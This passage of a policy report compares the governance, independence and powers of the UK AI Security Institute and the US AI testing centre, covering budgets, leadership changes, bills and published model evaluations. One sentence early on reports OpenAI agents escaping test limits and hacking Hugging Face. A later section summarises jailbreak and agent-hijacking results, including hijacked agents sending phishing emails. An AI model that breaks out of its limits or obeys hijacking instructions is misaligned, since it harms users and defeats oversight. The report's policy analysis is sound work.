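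Other critics doubt that voluntary cooperation is enough. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and datasets. In the House of Commons' *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still sufficient. She also objected to Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, taking a lobbying job at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funding agency. A statute for the UK AISI would do little about conflicts like Clifford's, which call for limits on outside jobs.

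Ministers reply that safety and growth support each other. According to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence*, Narayan told MPs in May 2026 that the government was building expertise in the UK AISI, developing an industry of private AI testers and regulating AI where people use it. In his September statement, he cited the institute's finding that the length of cyber tasks models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024. The government was evidently listening to the institute, which is the main advantage of keeping an evaluator inside government.

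The reply is weak because regulation at the point of use starts after a company has built and released a model. A regulator of employers that can examine biased hiring software still cannot stop a developer from releasing a model that helps people break into networks.

The plan for a testing industry could also give the institute a promotional role. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the institute to help British testing firms win contracts, and acknowledge that ministers would have to widen its remit for this. The institute would then have a stake in the success of firms whose methods it ought to criticise.

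### How enforcement differs from South Korea's

Britain divides enforcement among regulators that existed before the current AI boom. The Information Commissioner's Office enforces data protection law, including when an AI system uses personal data, and the Competition and Markets Authority handles anti-competitive conduct. Florian Ostmann told a House of Lords committee that both have an important role because they work across many industries, according to a UK Parliament transcript.

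In the invented case of Maru's hiring software, a rejected applicant in Britain could complain to the ICO about the use of personal data, and could use equality law if the software discriminated. Neither route would require the department that promotes AI to decide first whether the software was "high-impact".

| Task | Britain | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Promote AI | Cabinet Office and the business department | Science ministry |
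| Test advanced models | UK AISI, in the Cabinet Office | Korea AISI, in ETRI |
| Police AI's use of personal data | ICO | PIPC |
| Enforce a general AI law | No such law | Science ministry |

The regulators also face some pressure from growth policy. In the July 2025 answer, Clark described departments giving them "clear strategic direction" on AI and presented good regulation as a way to speed up AI's adoption. Still, a regulator with its own legal duties can resist that pressure more easily than a division inside the ministry that promotes AI.

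The British design leaves more gaps. Many regulators deal with some harms from AI but none coordinates the work, so some people cannot get redress, according to the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). The gap is wider for the most capable models. Britain has no frontier AI law under which it could stop the release of a new model that the UK AISI found to be dangerous. South Korea's science ministry has a conflict of interest, but it can order a company to suspend a product that breaks the AI Basic Act.

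### Calls for a bill and the prime minister's response

The Joint Committee on Human Rights published its report on 14 September 2026 and called for dedicated AI legislation. It found that the government had concentrated on growth but had also reduced some risks, especially to national security.

Two months later, the Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in Britain's rules in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee said Britain lacks, among other things, legal powers to obtain models or halt a release, independent checks on developers' safety claims, and compulsory incident reports. It wants to protect the institute's expertise but thinks a government that answers to Parliament should decide what risk is acceptable. On that view, the evaluator needs independence to reach its findings, and elected politicians should take responsibility for acting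 on them.

On 30 November, Burnham responded to the growing concern with a plan for an international "Manchester Compact", which Britain will pursue during its G20 presidency in 2027. Under the compact, humans would keep control of AI, developers would disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts would check how developers manage them. The institute will publish details of new international standards and offer its expertise to other countries.

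In its announcement, the Prime Minister's Office asks companies to cooperate and does not promise a law on access to models. A bill already before Parliament would tighten cyber security rules for essential services and data centres, but that is a separate matter from access to models.

Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee that must both pursue AI's opportunities and manage it safely. That gives safety a powerful sponsor, but it also means the same person will settle disputes between safety and growth.

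### The six questions for the UK AISI

1. Who appoints and can dismiss the head? The director runs part of a government department. No statute sets a term for the post or limits the grounds for removal.

2. Who controls its money and staff? The government sets the budget. The institute has nevertheless recruited leading specialists on lower salaries than companies pay, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri.

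3. Who chooses its work? The AI Security Institute's research agenda follows changes in AI's abilities and risks, and also the government's priorities. Developers decide whether it can test their unreleased models.

4. Who decides what it publishes? The institute publishes reports on its own website but withholds some methods and research aims because they are sensitive. It has no statutory right to publish if ministers object.

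5. What legal powers does it have? It has none to demand a model, inspect a company or stop a release.

6. Who can overrule it? Its findings do not bind anyone, as Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* points out. A developer can release a model despite a bad result, and ministers can decide to do nothing about it.

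## The US testing centre inside the Commerce Department

The US government's AI testing centre has had three names in three years. The Biden administration announced it in November 2023 as the US AI Safety Institute. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. In autumn 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Donald Trump said the government would officially call AI "superintelligence", according to IANS's *Trump plans to rename AI 'superintelligence'* (2026). Congress has never established the centre in law, so none of these changes needed congressional approval.

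The centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurement methods and technical standards. The department exists to help American business. NIST cannot regulate companies, but MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works with it, describes its mission as promoting American innovation and industrial competitiveness. Craig Burkhardt, then acting director of NIST, said when announcing an AI partnership with MITRE that the goal was to remove barriers to American AI innovation.

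The Commerce Secretary, like South Korea's science minister, is therefore responsible for both promoting AI and testing it. But the secretary does not enforce a general AI law, because the United States has none.

### The change of name and mission

President Joe Biden signed an executive order on AI safety on 30 October 2023, and the Commerce Department announced the US AI Safety Institute within days. The department appointed Elizabeth Kelly as the institute's first director in February 2024, and the first budget, in March, was $10 million, according to EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*. The institute remained in place after Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and Kelly left soon afterwards.

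Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name in June 2025. He said that national security had for too long been used as a cover for censorship and regulation, and that innovators would no longer be limited by such standards. This described the old institute poorly, because its guidance and testing agreements were voluntary.

The table compares the institute's 2024 aims with those in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, along with the models in its main published tests.

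| | 2024 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | National security, public safety and individual rights | "Demonstrable" risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons |
| Work abroad | Cooperate with other safety institutes | Oppose burdensome foreign regulation and secure American dominance of AI standards |
| Work with developers | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Main published tests | American models | Chinese models, with American ones for comparison |

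Dropping individual rights from the centre's mission probably matters more than dropping the word "safety", because the centre now has little reason to test whether hiring software treats applicants fairly.

The duty to oppose foreign regulation is also strange for a testing body. American officials might find South Korea's AI Basic Act burdensome, so the centre could end up lobbying against the rules of a country whose institute it works with. In March 2026 the centre listed five focus areas, according to a NIST presentation (2026). Two were about spreading American AI, one at home and one abroad. The others were tracking competition with China, supporting the secure use of American AI and protecting it from adversaries.

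### What changed in the testing

The testing changed less than the mission. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models before release. Later that year, the institute and its British counterpart tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 on biology, cyberattacks and software development. The centre still tests for biological and cyber risks.

The centre also gained access to more developers in 2026, when it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that cover tests before and after release, according to CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (2026). It had renegotiated its earlier agreements to fit Lutnick's directives. Because no statute defined the centre's work, Lutnick could change the terms of testing as well as the mission statement.

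The biggest change is in what the centre publishes. Its 2024 reports described what two American models could do, while its main reports since the renaming have been about Chinese models.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek

On 30 September 2025 the centre published a comparison of three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic. Trump's AI Action Plan had told it to evaluate leading Chinese models and publish the results. The testers ran 19 benchmarks, some public and some private, and NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that:

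- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- One American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance.
- With a common jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around safeguards), DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests. The American models answered 8%.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole login details.
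- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives.

The last ratio sounds worse than the underlying rates. On one set of questions, DeepSeek's V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, compared with 2 to 3% for the American models, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

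Lutnick said that the report showed "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The security results support a warning to businesses that use DeepSeek. But Lutnick used them to promote American products, much as South Korea's science ministry used its comparison of Kakao's Kanana with foreign models to promote Kanana.

### How the centre measures the gap with China

The centre's report on a later model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, shows its methods more clearly. The testers used nine benchmarks in five fields: cyber, software, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. They chose the benchmarks before seeing the results. Two of the benchmarks used questions that were not public, so DeepSeek had no access to them. The testers also reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that they had set the model up properly.

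To combine the scores, they borrowed a method from school exams that estimates the ability of each student and the difficulty of each question together. If a model's ability is θ and a task's difficulty is δ, the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

The centre scores each model's ability on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. A model succeeds half the time on tasks whose difficulty equals its ability. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. By this measure, GPT-5.5 would solve about 93% of tasks at a difficulty where DeepSeek solved half.

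NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* concluded that the Chinese model was about eight months behind the American frontier. DeepSeek's own results put the model roughly level with models that were two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the disagreement. DeepSeek scored 90% on a public science benchmark, close to GPT-5.5's 96%, but 44% on the centre's private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have trained on material resembling the public questions, or those questions may be too easy to separate good models from better ones.

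This report was also less favourable to American companies than the 2025 report. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper than the closest American competitor on five of seven benchmarks and beat Opus 4.6 on all three mathematics tests.

### Whether American and Chinese models get the same treatment

Within each comparison, the centre mostly gives both countries' models the same tasks, and it has reported results that favour China. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the Chinese model was probably the most capable downloadable model when it came out. According to NIST's full report, the model's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the American models, but publicly available hijacking attacks never succeeded against it. Reporting that favourable result suggests that the centre is not only trying to make Chinese AI look bad.

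The political tests are less even-handed. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* measured how often models agreed with Chinese Communist Party talking points. Kimi, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agreed with about 26% of them in Chinese and 7% in English. This is useful to know about a Chinese product, and the centre ran the same questions on GPT-5, but a test made up of Chinese talking points cannot detect a bias towards the American government.

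The centre's treatment of American and Chinese models differs most in what it publishes. These reports evaluate Chinese models and include American ones mainly for comparison. When the centre tests an American model under an agreement, the developer may be the main party to learn of any faults. In 2025, for example, the centre found two security holes in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, and OpenAI fixed them and described the work.

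Some of this difference is justified. The centre needs no permission to test a downloadable model, but an American company may share an unreleased one only if the testers promise confidentiality. It is also sensible to fix a security hole before announcing it. But the public gets detailed warnings about Chinese products and much less information about the American ones it is more likely to use. This imbalance suits a department that promotes American exports, even if every number in the reports is correct.

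### Secrecy since summer 2026

In July 2026 the centre and its British counterpart jointly tested Moonshot's Kimi K3. The model was well behind the best recent models at cyber tasks, according to NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). As of early December, this was the latest model test in NIST's list of AI news. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing reports on the safety of AI systems, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News.

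The centre still publishes guidance, including advice on handling incidents during AI training and testing. It is also taking comments until February 2027 on draft guidance for measuring how much AI helps people carry out tasks. These documents can improve other people's tests, but they contain no results for particular models.

The White House has also been secretive about testing. It finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Protect Democracy, a non-profit, sued federal agencies for information about the framework (Hale, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*, 2026). They reached an agreement that month, but the administration later declined to produce key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration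 Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

The government is justified in keeping the details of dangerous tests secret, but that does not explain why it would withhold the general rules for testing. It is also unclear why the model reports stopped. The centre lost its director around the same time, so disorganisation is as plausible a cause as political interference.

### Money, staff and leadership

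Congress gave the centre up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as its first budget. This is less than twice what Korea AISI gets and about an eighth of what the British institute gets, by the Associated Press's comparison. IFP, a Washington think tank, puts the centre's operating budget at $15 million and estimates that it needs at least $84 million a year to carry out its tasks under the AI Action Plan. Edaily counts 34 technical evaluators at the centre.

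The centre's leadership has been unstable. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired them within days. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Raman is also an under secretary of commerce, so the acting head holds a senior post in the department that promotes the industry. The centre still had no permanent head in early November.

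Control of the centre has been moving towards the White House. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, to help manage it. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cited The Information. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

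Two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that officials could change or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists wants nonpartisan or bipartisan experts to make policy. Supporters of the move think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money.

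Both sides have a point. Britain's institute gained influence by moving close to the prime minister, but it also keeps publishing. Outsiders have much less reassurance when the White House controls the American centre and keeps its own testing framework secret.

### What the lack of a statute allowed

Between January 2025 and October 2026 the administration renamed the centre twice, rewrote its mission, renegotiated its agreements, removed a director and moved control towards the White House. It could do this without a new law because the centre existed only by executive action. By contrast, when the South Korean government wanted to put the nuclear safety commission inside a ministry in 2013, it had to ask the National Assembly to change the law.

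The Trump administration kept the centre and its technical work. Testing for cyberattacks and biological weapons continued because it served Trump's national security goals as well as Biden's safety goals. Work on individual rights lacked this shared support. An institute not established by statute can keep its experts and methods under a new government, but mostly to work on the risks that government cares about.

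South Korea's Act already mentions a safety institute, but only permits the minister to run one. Even requiring the government to keep an institute open would not protect its independence if the law let the government replace the director, stop the institute's reports or restrict its testing to foreign models.

### Bills in Congress

On 25 June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a Republican from California, that would establish the centre in law and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). An authorisation only sets a spending limit, so Congress would still have to provide the money each year.

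Obernolte called $20 million insufficient and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew the right amount. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts the centre could hire.

The bill would make the centre much harder to abolish but would leave it inside NIST. Roll Call's account of the bill mentions neither a fixed term for the director nor a duty to publish. The events of 2026 suggest that a fixed term and a duty to publish would matter more to the centre's independence than another name.

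Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, have also drafted a broader framework that would write the centre into law, set rules for frontier models and override many state AI laws. The centre would have a firmer legal basis, but if the new federal rules were weak, fewer officials could act on its findings.

Another bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme in the Energy Department. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced it in September 2025. Developers of advanced models would have to take part before deploying them, or pay a penalty of at least $1 million a day. The bill would give evaluators the right of access that the current centre lacks, and would take the work away from the Commerce Department, which promotes business.

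The Energy Department also has experience with nuclear secrets and runs large computing laboratories. But it has its own stake in AI through the Genesis Mission, a research programme that NIST has joined. The bill would reduce the conflict between evaluating AI and promoting it commercially, but it would not make the evaluators independent of the president.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill in September 2026 to ban artificial superintelligence. A ban would make an independent evaluator more important, because somebody would have to decide which models counted as superintelligent, and developers would have far more at stake in the tests than they do now. AI bills were making little progress in Congress at the time, according to *Congress goes quiet as AI safety concerns mount* (Irwin, 2026).

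### Who enforces the rules

The centre cannot punish anyone, and no other agency enforces a general AI law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers, the Food and Drug Administration reviews medical software, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order recalls of self-driving cars. In September 2026 Trump favoured self-regulation and said the Justice Department and the FBI could deal with wrongdoing. The administration has not said how it will monitor the voluntary safety pact it asked the leading companies to follow.

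The government can still act forcefully. In June 2026 it allowed only citizens to use Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, according to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost* (2026), an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. The centre cannot impose such a restriction, whatever its tests find.

States fill some of the gaps. California requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, and its attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and told the Commerce Secretary to identify the burdensome ones. The Commerce Department therefore houses the testing centre while helping to remove rules under which states might act on its results.

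The rights of a job applicant rejected by software from Maru, an invented company, would depend on where they applied. New York City requires an independent bias audit of hiring software if its score outweighs every other criterion, even when a recruiter makes the final choice. Employers there must also tell candidates that they use it. South Korea's guideline would not cover the same software. An applicant elsewhere in the United States might have only discrimination law to rely on.

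### The six questions for the US centre

1. Who appoints and can dismiss the head? The administration can do both at will, as it showed in April 2026. No statute sets a term or limits the grounds for dismissal.

2. Who controls its money and staff? Congress sets the budget. The Commerce Department employs the staff, but the White House is taking over the direction of senior officials.

3. Who chooses its work? The president's AI Action Plan and the Commerce Secretary set the priorities. The centre can test any downloadable model, but developers decide whether it sees their unreleased ones.

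4. Who decides what it publishes? The administration does. The centre has no statutory duty to publish its findings or explain why it has withheld them.

5. What legal powers does it have? It has none to demand a model or documents, or to stop a release.

6. Who can overrule it? The Commerce Secretary and the White House can redirect or ignore its work. Developers can also ignore its findings, unless another agency or a state has the power to act on them.
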